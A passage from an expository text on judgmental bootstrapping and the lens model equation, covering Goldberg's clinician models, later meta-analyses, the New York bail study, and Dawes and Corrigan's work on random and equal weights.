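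The equation follows from splitting the criterion and the ratings each into a part predicted by its regression formula and a remainder. If both variables are scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the predicted part of the criterion has a standard deviation of Rₑ and its remainder has one of √(1 − Rₑ²). The corresponding values for the ratings are Rₛ and √(1 − Rₛ²). A regression remainder is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, so neither variable's remainder correlates with the other's predicted part. The correlation between the criterion and the ratings is therefore the sum of two terms. The predicted parts contribute their correlation times their standard deviations, G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and the remainders likewise contribute C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

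Goldberg used the equation to find the validity of the judge's model, which he called rₘ. The model is itself a weighted sum of the cues, so a weighted sum fitted to its predictions fits them perfectly. Its consistency is 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and

rₘ = G·Rₑ.

Subtracting the judge's validity gives the model's advantage:

Δ = rₘ − rₐ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

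The model is a weighted sum, so it applies the judge's rule consistently but leaves out some of what the judge knows. It is more accurate than the judge whenever the judge loses more validity through inconsistency than they gain from that extra knowledge.

If a weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion perfectly, Rₑ is 1 and the second term is zero, because the judge's other knowledge has nothing left to explain. The model is then more accurate than any judge with positive validity, unless the judge is perfectly consistent, in which case they are equally accurate. As Rₛ approaches 1, both terms go to zero. A model that reproduces every judgment also reproduces the judge's mistakes. A more complicated formula that was flexible enough to match every rating in every future case, including the slips, would also be no more accurate than the judge.

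As Rₛ approaches 1, 1 − Rₛ shrinks faster than √(1 − Rₛ²). When Rₛ is .99, the first is .01 and the second is still .14. If C is positive, a sufficiently consistent judge will therefore predict slightly better than the model. Such a judge has little noise for the model to remove, so most of what the model leaves out is knowledge.

The formula also shows that consistency makes predictions worse when G is negative, meaning that the judge's weights point the wrong way. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers, who in several experiments were biased against surprising and important findings. He writes that researchers with such findings should hope reviewing is unreliable, because otherwise they might never get published.

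The equation, like the validities it explains, ignores errors of level and spread. Hall and Oppenheimer measured these errors directly by having people recruited online estimate the value of 25 used cars from their age and mileage. Inconsistency looked like a much bigger problem than poor weights when measured with correlations, but a smaller one when measured in dollars. The participants' estimates were on average $1,530 away from the formulas fitted to them, and those formulas were $3,638 away from the best formula. A model of the judge removes the inconsistency but keeps the formula's errors, so it may rank cars better than the person did and still misprice all of them.

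### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg tested judgmental bootstrapping on data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that yields 11 scores. The criterion for accuracy was the diagnosis from the patient's own clinic, which was psychosis for 47% of them and neurosis for the rest. Clinic staff had based these diagnoses mainly on the patient's past and present behaviour.

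Meehl had picked this task because it should have been hard for a weighted sum. Experts on the MMPI believed that psychotic and neurotic profiles differed in the pattern of their scores, which a weighted sum would miss. He had 29 clinical psychologists with varying amounts of training rate each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Their ratings had to follow a fixed bell-shaped distribution, so their assumptions about how common psychosis is could not affect the results.

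For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a model, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to the clinician's ratings without using the diagnoses. He then compared how well the clinician and the model predicted the diagnoses. The clinicians' average validity was .28, ranging from .14 to .39, and the average validity of their models was .31. The model did better than its clinician in 25 of the 29 cases. (Dawes, describing the study in 1979, gives the number as 26.) In the other four cases, the clinician was ahead by .01 or less.

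The average values of the terms in the equation show where the difference comes from. G was .68, Rₑ was .46, 1 − Rₛ was .23 and C was .08. The square roots, √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²), were .89 and .64. So

Δ = .68 × .46 × .23 − .08 × .89 × .64 = .072 − .046 = .026,

or about .03, in line with the difference between .28 and .31. Removing the clinicians' inconsistency was worth about .07, but nearly two thirds of this gain went on replacing the valid knowledge that the formula dropped. If G, Rₑ and C had stayed the same and the clinicians had been more consistent, the advantage would have disappeared at an Rₛ of about .90. Their actual average was .77.

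Goldberg had fitted these models to ratings of the same profiles he tested them on, an advantage they wouldn't have in practice. He therefore repeated the comparison, fitting the models to only some of the profiles and testing both the models and the clinicians on the rest.

| Profiles used to fit the model | Profiles used for the comparison | Clinicians whose model did better | Average advantage of the model |
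|---|---|---|---|
| 861 | the same 861 | 86% | .03 |
| about 430 | the other half | 86% | .03 |
| 215 | 646 | 79% | .02 |
| 123 | 738 | 79% | .02 |
| 86 | 775 | 72% | .02 |

Even with a tenth of the profiles, most of the models still did better than their clinicians. The share fell because of overfitting, since a regression that estimates 11 weights from 86 ratings will partly fit the clinician's slips. It fell more steeply in the clinic where the clinicians were most accurate. All 29 models did better than their clinicians there when Goldberg used all 200 patients' profiles, but only 62% did when he used 33.

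The most accurate clinician had a validity of .39 and his model .42, but the best model, at .43, came from a colleague whose own validity was .36. This can happen because a model's validity depends only on G and Rₑ, so a judge who weights the cues well but applies those weights inconsistently can be mediocre and still yield an excellent model. Across the 29 clinicians, consistency was unrelated to accuracy, so an organisation can't find its best judges by picking the most consistent ones.

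The models were more accurate than the clinicians in five of the seven clinics, so the results are less uniform than the totals suggest. In the clinic with 181 patients, the clinicians' average validity was .20 and their models' was only .13. G was .24 in that clinic, so the clinicians' weights were a poor match for the best ones and applying them consistently helped little, while C was .19, the highest of the seven.

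The criterion is also a problem. For more than half of the patients, the staff who made the diagnosis had seen the patient's MMPI results, so the diagnosis may partly reflect how clinicians usually read such profiles. The staff had not seen the results for 300 patients at three clinics, including the clinic where the models did worst. Weighting Goldberg's results by the number of patients gives the models an average advantage of about .04 in the clinics whose staff had seen the test, and a deficit of about .02 in those whose staff had not. With so few clinics, this difference may be chance, but it makes the study better evidence for how the mechanism works than for how large the advantage is in a typical setting. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) combined the conditions under which a model should do better with the results of many earlier studies,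 and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Later meta-analyses have measured the gain.

### What the clinicians knew that their models did not contain

Because C was positive, the clinicians must have been using something valid besides their weights, but for nearly three decades nobody could identify it. Goldberg tested 65 of the patterns that clinicians commonly look for in MMPI profiles. Only one was significantly related to the variation in the diagnoses that a weighted sum left unexplained, which is no more than chance would produce.

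Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, found a likely answer by working in the opposite direction, first looking for patterns in the clinicians' ratings and then checking whether the same patterns predicted the diagnoses. The important pattern was scatter, meaning how much the scores within a group of scales differ from one another. He calculated it as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each score and the group's average.

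Suppose two patients have the same average on two scales associated with psychosis, one for mania and one for schizophrenia. The first patient scored moderately on both, and the second scored high on mania and low on schizophrenia. A formula that weights the scales equally gives both patients the same score. But the clinics would diagnose psychosis from one strong symptom, so the second patient is more likely to have received that diagnosis. Similarly, more scatter among the neurotic scales made a diagnosis of neurosis more likely.

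Ganzach added the two scatter measures to the best known formula for the task, a sum of three of the scores minus two others. When he fitted the weights on a separate set of patients and tested them on Meehl's 861, validity rose from .44 to .46, and when he swapped the two sets, it rose from .41 to .45. Clinicians whose ratings depended more on scatter also tended to have a higher C, with a correlation of .57 for the psychotic scales. These patterns were no less valid for the 300 patients whose diagnosis did not depend on the test, so they are probably not just a habit that the clinicians shared with the clinics' staff.

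The clinicians' unmodelled knowledge was therefore real, though small. A weighted sum of the original scores cannot include it, but a model of the judge can if the analyst knows what to look for. In *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment* (1995), an earlier analysis of the same ratings, Ganzach found that formulas with scatter terms fitted the clinicians' ratings better than a weighted sum did. Adding such terms is risky because not every pattern in people's judgments is valid. Ganzach also found a pattern in how the clinicians combined the neurotic and psychotic scales, but it did not predict the diagnoses.

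### Averaging the clinicians instead

Goldberg also tried to remove noise by averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings of each profile. This composite judge had a validity of .35, compared with .28 for the typical clinician and .31 for the typical clinician's model. He then fitted a weighted sum to the composite's ratings. Its validity was .33, so the model was slightly less accurate than the composite, although modelling had helped 25 of the 29 clinicians individually.

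| | Typical clinician | Composite judge |
|---|---|---|
| G | .68 | .72 |
| Rₑ | .46 | .46 |
| Rₛ | .77 | .89 |
| C | .08 | .13 |
| Validity from the weighted sum, G·Rₑ·Rₛ | .24 | .29 |
| Validity from other knowledge, C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²) | .05 | .05 |
| Validity of the judge | .28 | .35 |
| Validity of the model, G·Rₑ | .31 | .33 |

For the composite, the formula for the model's advantage gives

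Δ = .72 × .46 × .11 − .13 × .89 × .45 = .036 − .052 = −.016.

The first term is only half as large as it was for the typical clinician because averaging had already removed most of the noise, leaving very little for a formula to remove.

Averaging keeps the knowledge that the clinicians share. A weighted sum left 41% of the variance in a typical clinician's ratings unexplained (1 − .77²). If all of that had been independent noise, and the clinicians had used similar weights, averaging 29 of them would have raised Rₛ to about .99. It reached only .89, so the clinicians must have shared some of their departures from a weighted sum. Ganzach's *Nonlinear Models of Clinical Judgment: Communal Nonlinearity and Nonlinear Accuracy* later proposed a way to measure these shared departures. They make up much more of the unexplained remainder in the composite than in one person's ratings, which is why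 C rises from .08 to .13. Fitting a weighted sum to the composite discards this remainder after averaging has removed most of its noise. With the composite's values of G and C, the model would be more accurate than the composite only if Rₛ were below about .78.

Averaging the clinicians' ratings also improved the weights. The clinicians weighted the 11 scores differently, and averaging cancelled some of their individual errors, so G rose from .68 to .72. The model of the composite also benefits, which is why it did better than the typical clinician's model. Fitting a weighted sum to an average of ratings gives the average of the individual weights, so the composite model's validity is exactly what Goldberg got by averaging the predictions of the 29 separate models.

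Goldberg concluded that pooling the judgments of several people may generally improve accuracy more than modelling does. He cited a 1967 study by Winkler, in which people forecast the winning margins of football games over a season and their combined forecasts always did better than the average individual. With fewer judges, some noise remains in the average, and modelling might still help. Cooke's study of six MMPI experts found that their average was more reliable than any one of them, but the study couldn't determine whether a model of the average was more valid.

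Pooling requires all 29 clinicians to rate every new patient, while a formula needs their ratings only once. Goldberg advised averaging the judges if their time is cheap or if a small gain in accuracy matters a great deal, and otherwise using a model of the composite. A cheaper option is to model only the clinician whose ratings correlate most highly with the composite. Models of clinicians who were very similar to the composite did about as well as the composite did. Models of less typical clinicians were either much better or much worse, and nobody could have told which without a criterion.

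## How large is the gain, and when does it disappear?

Replacing a judge with a model of that judge raises validity by about .07 to .09 on average. The gain is larger when the judge is inconsistent and the cues predict the outcome well. It almost disappears for experts. In about a third of the tasks in one large collection, the models did no better than the judges.

### The average gain

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered 78 papers from 1954 to 2006 that reported the terms of the lens model equation, covering 259 task settings and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' validity averaged .55 and their models' averaged .64. If predictions and outcomes follow a normal distribution, at these averages the judges would put 69% of pairs in the right order and the models 72%.

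These validities are much higher than those of the clinicians in Goldberg's study, partly because 208 of the 259 settings were laboratory tasks, most with only two or three cues. Experimenters often generated the right answers in a way that left C at zero, so participants could not know anything valid that a weighted sum would miss. The average gain was .10 in the laboratory and .06 in the 48 field settings.

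Kaufmann and Wittmann tried to stay closer to real decisions by excluding studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. This left 52 tasks from 35 studies, with 1,110 models of judges. The average gain was .07, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. It was .12 for novices, who were mostly students, and .03 for experts, with an interval from −.07 to .10.

Kaufmann and Wittmann report a positive gain in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their task-by-task list shows 35 positive gains, six that are zero to two decimal places, and 11 negative ones. Two of the positive gains, .73 and .67, come from a 1978 study in which eight students predicted other people's scores on an attitude scale. Camerer had put the gain in that study at .08. Since Kaufmann and Wittmann weight each task by its number of judges, dropping the two entries lowers the novices' average only from .12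 to about .10.

They also corrected the terms of the equation for measurement error and similar distortions, which was possible for 44 of the tasks. This raised the average gain from .07 to .23, but .23 is an estimate of what better measurement would show, not a gain observed in any study. The corrected results also seem to show experts gaining more than novices, the opposite of the main analysis, probably because of a labelling error. The uncorrected gains printed beside them for the same 44 tasks are .13 for experts and .02 for novices, but the task-by-task list gives about .02 for experts and .13 for novices.

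In Armstrong's review of 11 published comparisons, the models were more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and about equal in two. The most one-sided result came from a study in which 98 psychology graduate students forecast the first-year grades of 110 new students. Every graduate student's model was more accurate than the student, and most of the models were also more accurate than the best student and the students' combined forecast. In another study, 13 managers forecast how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in a year. Their models reduced the average error by 6.4%, and the models' largest errors were about a fifth smaller than the managers'.

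The models' one loss came from the Israeli army, where 116 interviewers had rated 26,197 conscripts' chances of success. The interviewers' overall ratings correlated .230 with the conscripts' later disciplinary records, and the predictions of models of the interviewers correlated .216. Armstrong attributes the loss to the interviewers giving credit for independence, which has no obvious bearing on discipline, and the models applying this mistake consistently. That can't be the whole explanation, because by the lens model equation, a model with positive validity can do worse than its judge only if C is positive. The interviewers' ratings must therefore have contained something valid that a weighted sum of the six cues did not.

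A model can save judges a great deal of time. Armstrong cites a hospital where 12 physicians spent about 64 physician-days choosing interns from 200 applicants, reading the files and attending two all-day meetings. He estimates that a clerk could enter the data for a model in less than a day. Models can also save money. Researchers fitted rules to managers' past production decisions at four companies, which made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint, and found that following the rules would have improved on the actual decisions at three of them.

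### When the criterion is someone's opinion

Camerer concluded that people can apply bootstrapping "blindly" when information about the criterion is missing or vague, and be confident that it improves their predictions. But researchers can measure the improvement only when they have a criterion, so this conclusion assumes that judges behave much the same with or without a clear one.

The closest thing to a test is the tasks whose criterion is itself a human judgment, as it usually is for a reward model. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only four such tasks.

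| Task | Criterion | Judges | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the severity of heart failure | One physician's judgment | 13 physicians | .08 |
| Decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant | A guideline expert | 40 general practitioners | −.05 |
| Rate applicants for graduate study | Faculty ratings | One admissions committee | .06 |
| Guess which of two bags a sequence of chips came from | A hypothetical judge | 22 students | .15 |

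The weighted average gain for these tasks was .03, with an interval from −.19 to .25 that is consistent with a large gain, no gain or a substantial loss. The gain was .08 (interval .01 to .14) for the 33 tasks with an objective criterion, such as actual stock prices or marathon times, but the difference between .03 and .08 could easily be due to chance.

### What makes the gain larger or smaller

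Karelaia and Hogarth sorted their settings by the kind of task and the kind of judge.

| | Task settings | Judges' validity | Average gain from using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges received the cues as given values | 211 | .55 | .10 |
| Judges had to infer the cues | 40 | .60 | .05 |
| Cues unrelated to each other | 106 | .61 | .11 |
| Some redundancy among cues | 78 | .53 | .09 |
| High redundancy | 25 | .54 | .04 |
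| Novices | 200 | .56 | .11 |
| Judges with some training | 29 | .59 | .05 |
| Experts | 27 | .49 | .01 |

These groups overlap. For example, every field study had more than three cues and some redundancy. Karelaia and Hogarth therefore ran a regression on the 150 settings with enough information, to estimate the effect of each condition while holding the others fixed.

The judge's consistency, Rₛ, mattered most. A rise of .10 in Rₛ reduced the gain by about .056, while a rise of .10 in Rₑ, the predictability of the outcome, increased it by only about .012. A higher C also reduced the gain. The lens model equation predicts the direction of all three effects.

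The gain is about half as large when judges must infer the cues themselves as when they receive them. A doctor examining a patient has to notice what matters and estimate how serious it is, while a participant in an experiment usually gets a sheet of numbers. The doctor may also pick up information that the analyst never recorded. C averaged .13 when judges inferred the cues and .03 when they received them.

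Redundant cues correlate with one another, as test scores and grades do. Suppose a professor relies on test scores on Monday and on grades on Tuesday. This inconsistency does little harm if the two usually agree, because the ratings will be nearly the same on both days, but it would change the order of the applicants if the two were unrelated. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that this interchangeability of cues explains why models lose their advantage as redundancy rises.

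Expertise matters less because experts are steadier than because they know more. Putting the experts' average values of G, Rₑ, Rₛ and C into the equation gives

Δ = .68 × .74 × .17 − .17 × .67 × .56 = .086 − .064 = .022.

The same calculation for novices gives .141 − .011 = .130. (The actual gains, .01 for experts and .11 for novices, differ slightly because multiplying averages is not the same as averaging products.) Removing inconsistency would raise the experts' validity by .09, but they lose most of that gain because the model drops their other knowledge, which novices mostly lack. The experts were still less accurate overall than the novices, with a validity of .49 against .56, largely because they had harder tasks.

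The best direct comparison of experts and novices included only two experts and two students. They forecast temperature and rainfall in four weather tasks, and the gain was zero in all four. A model has little room to improve on forecasters who are already very accurate.

With the predictability of the outcome held fixed, the gain was smaller in settings where judges could practise over several rounds. The raw average gain was larger in those settings, at .10 compared with .07 where judges could not practise, but their outcomes were also more predictable.

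Similar tasks can produce very different results, so the average gain is a poor guide to any one application. In the study of IQ estimates from Rorschach tests that Hammond analysed in 1955, the models gained .05. In a 1963 study by Grebstein, clinicians estimated IQ from ten Rorschach scores for each of 30 patients, and their models did worse than the clinicians by .14 and .17. The models of five students did worse than the students by .19.

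### Testing the model on the cases used to build it

Most of these estimates come from G·Rₑ, which researchers usually calculate on the same cases they used to fit the model. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can really test a model's validity. G·Rₑ is accurate for the fitted cases but overestimates how well the model will do on new ones, for two reasons.

The regression can overfit to the judge's slips. It can also absorb some of the judge's knowledge. Suppose a judge correctly senses that a few patients are dangerous for reasons the cues don't capture. If those patients happen to be young, the regression will give youth extra weight, which improves its predictions for them but not for the next group.

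Both effects are small if there are many cases and few cues, and Goldberg's models kept most of their advantage on new profiles. Many other studies were much smaller. In one from 1983, 30 psychologists and psychiatrists used 19 cues to predict which of 40 patients would be violent in their first week in hospital. Even if the ratings were random, a regression with 19 cues and 40 cases would appear to explain 19/39, or 49%, of their variance on average. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a gain of .06 for this study, which is very weak evidence of a gain on new patients.

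Armstrong marks five of his 11 studies as having used the same cases for fitting and testing. Of the other six, four had gains, one was a tie and one was the loss in the Israeli army, so the advantage does not come entirely from testing on the fitting cases. In one of the four, five securities analysts forecast returns for 20 securities from 22 cues, which left more cues than cases for fitting. The researchers reduced the number of cues by a method that Armstrong considers poor practice, but on 15 new securities the models were still more accurate than the analysts in 72% of the comparisons.

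### The dispute over the loan officers

In 1976 Robert Libby published evidence against bootstrapping. He used data from the bankruptcy study in which a statistical method had done better than loan officers. In that study, 43 officers had used five financial ratios to judge 60 large corporations. Libby fitted a model to each officer's judgments, and the model did better than the officer in only 23% of cases.

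Goldberg reanalysed the data in the same year and found that the ratios were severely skewed, with extreme values for a few firms. Suppose a ratio lies between 0 and 3 for most firms but is 40 for one. A loan officer would probably regard 40 as high, much like 3. In a weighted sum, 40 counts more than 13 times as much as 3, and a weight small enough to keep that firm's score sensible is too small to separate the others. Goldberg transformed the ratios to reduce the skew and refitted the models, which then did better than 72% of the officers.

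Goldberg's correction is convincing because it used no information about which firms had failed and only let the weighted sum follow the officers' reasoning more closely. But he made it knowing that the original models had done worse than the officers, and he tested the new models on the same 60 firms. The average gain was only .03. The officers may not have had much noise to remove, since they gave the same answer 89% of the time when Libby repeated ten of the firms. The dispute shows that a model can do worse than the judge, even when the judge's rule is simple, if the cues aren't on a scale that suits a weighted sum.

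### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, ran a much larger test, using the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues call a failure to appear a "crime" in these data, so their main results concern missed court dates.

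"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" trained an algorithm on the outcomes of New York City bail cases, so it makes statistical predictions rather than modeling the judge. The algorithm uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small branching rules and so can represent patterns that a weighted sum would miss. Its cues included the current charge, the defendant's age and the criminal record, but not race. If the city had released the same share of defendants as the judges did, 73.6%, but had chosen them by the algorithm's predictions, crime would have fallen by 24.7%. Or the city could have kept crime the same and jailed about 42% fewer people.

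These figures depend on a guess about the defendants whom judges jailed, since nobody knows whether they would have appeared in court. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This assumption would be wrong if judges had jailed people for good reasons missing from the records. In the paper's example, judges might jail every young defendant with gang tattoos, which the records don't mention. The algorithm would then treat all young defendants as if they were as safe as those without tattoos.

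Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court. To see how much this could matter, "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" assumes that the most lenient judges made no mistakes, so every defendant they jailed would have missed court. Under this assumption, the reduction in crime shrank from 24.7% to 14.4%. Most of the gain remained because it came mainly from jailing high-risk defendants whom judges had released, and their behaviour is on record. Judges released about half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

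Kleinberg and colleagues then asked whether a model of the judges would do better than the judges. They trained the same kind of algorithm to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant, using the defendant's characteristics but no information about who later missed court. They call this model the predicted judge and cite Dawes's work on judgmental bootstrapping as its precedent.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the predicted judge only on people the judges had released, to avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency and started with the defendants the most lenient group had released. They then simulated jailing more of these defendants, beginning with those the predicted judge was most likely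 to jail, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group. If the stricter judges were using valid information that the records lack, they should have prevented more crime than the predicted judge did at the same jailing rate.

| Group of judges | Extra defendants jailed, compared with the most lenient group | Fall in crime: actual judges | Fall in crime: predicted judge | Fall in crime: algorithm trained on outcomes |
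|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 percentage points | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The predicted judge did better than the actual judges at every level. It could have matched the second group's 9.9% reduction by jailing 4.7 percentage points more defendants instead of 6.6. Kleinberg and colleagues describe it as getting roughly halfway to the algorithm trained on outcomes, though the figures in the table put it between a third and a half of the way. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from errors that the judges share.

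The judges had more information than the model, including the defendant's demeanour in court. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, was on balance noise. The judges treated low-risk defendants consistently. They were most erratic about high-risk defendants, who mattered most, and treated some as dangerous and others with similar risk as safe.

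The predicted judge learned from many judges, so its advantage could come from averaging them, as with Goldberg's composite, rather than from removing each judge's inconsistency. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained separate models on the decisions of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases. They show results for the seven judges with the most cases, and all seven models did better than the stricter groups of judges. Averaging therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain. However, they compared each model with other judges' decisions, so unlike Goldberg's study, theirs doesn't measure how much each model improved on its own judge.

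The test also counts only missed court dates, so a judge who sensibly jailed someone because of an unrecorded threat to a witness would look noisy. Kleinberg and colleagues partly address this with a second set of records, covering 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties, most of them in places where judges also consider public safety. When they counted new arrests as well as missed court dates in these records, the predicted judge again did better than the actual judges.

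## Does the model capture the judge's skill, or would almost any weights do?

Almost any weights predict about as well as the judge's, provided that each cue counts in the right direction. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared models of judges with randomly weighted sums, which on average predicted about as well. Equal weights predicted better than either. So most of a model's advantage over its judge comes from applying a fixed rule to well-chosen cues, and little comes from the judge's particular weights.

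### Drawing the weights at random

Goldberg had compared each model only with its judge. A model could beat its judge because the judge's weights are good or just because a formula is consistent. A formula with random weights is equally consistent but contains none of the judge's views about which cues matter more, so the difference in accuracy between it and the model of the judge measures how much those views contribute. In a 1972 talk, Dawes said that the question had once seemed too absurd to answer, and that he gave it to a research assistant on a day when he could think of nothing better for the assistant to do.

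Dawes and Corrigan standardised every cue to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test score in the hundreds would not outweigh a grade average between 0 and 4. They fixed the sign of each cue in advance, so that a higher value always predicted a higher criterion. For each cue, they then drew a number from a normal distribution and used its absolute value as the weight. They built 10,000 such models for each data set and averaged their validities. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution gave essentially the same results.

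Two of the data sets were Goldberg's clinicians and the ellipses of Yntema and Torgerson. Two more used ten measures of 90 first-year psychology students at the University of Illinois, among them aptitude scores, college grades and other students' ratings of how extraverted they were. Eighty other Illinois students and 41 Oregon students predicted the grades of these 90. The last data set was the Oregon admissions file. Dawes published these average validities in 1979:

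| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on the criterion, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
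| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

The models did better than the judges in every row, as earlier studies of bootstrapping suggested they would. But random weights did at least as well as the models in three rows and were only .01 behind for the clinicians. The judges' weights were clearly better than random ones only for the ellipses, where participants had learned the true value after each estimate. Equal weights did even better there, because the experimenters' formula treated size, shape and greyness alike.

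In a 1972 talk, Dawes said "I was wrong" about the explanation he had given in 1971, but added that he was not quite ready to give up the idea that a model distils an expert's knowledge.

The Oregon admissions case is the most quoted of the five, but it is the weakest evidence. The committee's .19 is based on so few students that its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .56, so the committee may have been as good as the equal weights at .48. The Illinois grades are stronger evidence. None of the Illinois or Oregon judges did better than equal weights, but five of Goldberg's 29 clinicians did.

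### Why the weights matter so little

Validity changes slowly as weights move away from their best values, a property decision theorists call a flat maximum. For example, one person might combine two uncorrelated standardised cues as X + 2Y and another as 2X + Y. The covariance of the two sums is 2 + 2 = 4, and each sum has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so they correlate 4/5, or .80. If X and Y correlate *r*, the two sums correlate (4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*). At *r* = .5 that is .93, so an admissions office would rank applicants in much the same order with either formula.

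In the simplest case, a single cue whose best weight is *b*, using *b* + *c* instead raises the mean squared error of the predictions by *c*², so small mistakes add very little error. Dawes gave the example of a cue that correlates .71 with the criterion, which leaves an error of about .50. Misjudging the weight by .3, a serious mistake, raises the error to about .59. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) used the same result to show that if the best weight is .9, any weight between .8 and 1 raises the error by at most 1% of the variance in the criterion.

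With more cues, the positive correlations that usually exist among them help keep a weighted sum close to the plain average. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* gives a lower limit for the correlation between the two. The limit is the smallest of the cues' average correlations, where each cue's average covers all the cues and includes its correlation of 1 with itself. For three cues that each correlate .5 with the others, the limit is (1 + .5 + .5)/3, or .67, however unequal the weights.

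Dawes also gave a short proof that equal weights must do better than random ones do on average. Suppose there are M standardised cues, each with a positive correlation with the criterion. The validity of their sum is

(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / √(M + M(M − 1)·r̄),

where r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of cues. Since r̄ can't be more than 1, the square root can't be more than M, so the validity of the sum is at least the average of the separate validities. It is higher unless the cues are perfect copies of each other. Three unrelated cues with validities of .30, for instance, have a sum with a validity of .90/√3, or .52.

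We can treat each of the 10,000 random models as a cue. Each has some positive validity, so averaging them all must predict better than the individual models do on average. Averaging cancels the random differences between weights and leaves every original cue with practically the same weight, which gives the equal-weights model.

By the lens model equation, the validity of any weighted sum equals its correlation with the best weighted sum multiplied by the best sum's validity. For the Illinois grades, the best sum had a validity of .69 on the cases used to fit it. The models of the Illinois judges had a validity of .50, so they correlated about .72 with the best sum on average, compared with .74 for the random models and .87 for the equal-weights model. The judges' opinions about the cues brought their models no closer to the best weights than chance did.

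### Keeping the cues and removing the consistency

A model with random weights lacks the judge's skill at weighting but is still consistent. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, removed consistency as well. They used the archives of a consulting firm whose psychologists had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company and a food retailer. The candidates were interviewed, took ability and personality tests, and took part in group discussions. The psychologists rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership, communication and motivation, and then gave an overall rating. The criterion was a supervisor's later rating of the candidate's job performance.

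Yu and Kuncel ran two simulations, each 10,000 times on each of three data sets. In one, they drew seven weights between 0 and .5 and applied them to every candidate. In the other, they drew seven new weights for each candidate.

| | Financial company, 231 candidates | Retailer 1980–88, 195 candidates | Retailer 1989–99, 421 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
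| New random weights for each candidate (average) | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| One random set for all candidates (average) | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best weights for these candidates | .25 | .40 | .30 |

Both simulations used the same ratings and drew weights from the same range, so the gap between them is due to consistency alone. Redrawing the weights cut validity roughly in half in all three data sets. A single random set of weights did better than the psychologists in 77% of the runs at the financial company and in every run at the retailer.

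At the retailer, the psychologists were on average about as accurate as weights redrawn at random for each candidate. Yu and Kuncel report that the redrawn weights did better than the psychologists in only 8% of the runs for the earlier retailer data, which is hard to reconcile with both averaging .16. At the financial company, the psychologists were clearly more accurate than the redrawn weights, so they had some idea of what mattered.

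These psychologists may each have been consistent. Each data set pools ratings from 23 to 30 assessors, who each rated too few candidates to be studied separately. If one assessor was strict and another lenient, the pooled ratings would lose validity even if both were consistent. A single formula removes this variation between people as well as the variation within each person.

The values for the best weights in the last row are also inflated, because Yu and Kuncel fitted those weights to the same candidates they tested them on. The Wherry-Lord correction lowers the values to about .18, .36 and .27. By that estimate, the ideal weights would have done no better than equal weights at the financial company, and better by .03 and .05 at the retailer.

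### What the judges contribute

Models with random weights still depend on people to choose the cues and decide whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. At the consulting firm, the psychologists also produced the cues, which were their own seven ratings. Dawes thought experts are good at this work but bad at combining the cues. He and Corrigan concluded that a forecaster mainly needs to pick the right cues and add them up.

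The loan officers in Libby's study fit this description. They had asked for the five financial ratios, and one of these, the ratio of assets to liabilities, correctly classified 48 of the 60 firms when used alone. The officers averaged 44.4 and Libby's models of them averaged 43.3. Only nine of the 43 officers did better than the ratio. The officers had thus asked for an excellent cue but lost some of its accuracy by combining it with the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, though, because it is easier to pick the best of five ratios once the bankruptcies are known.

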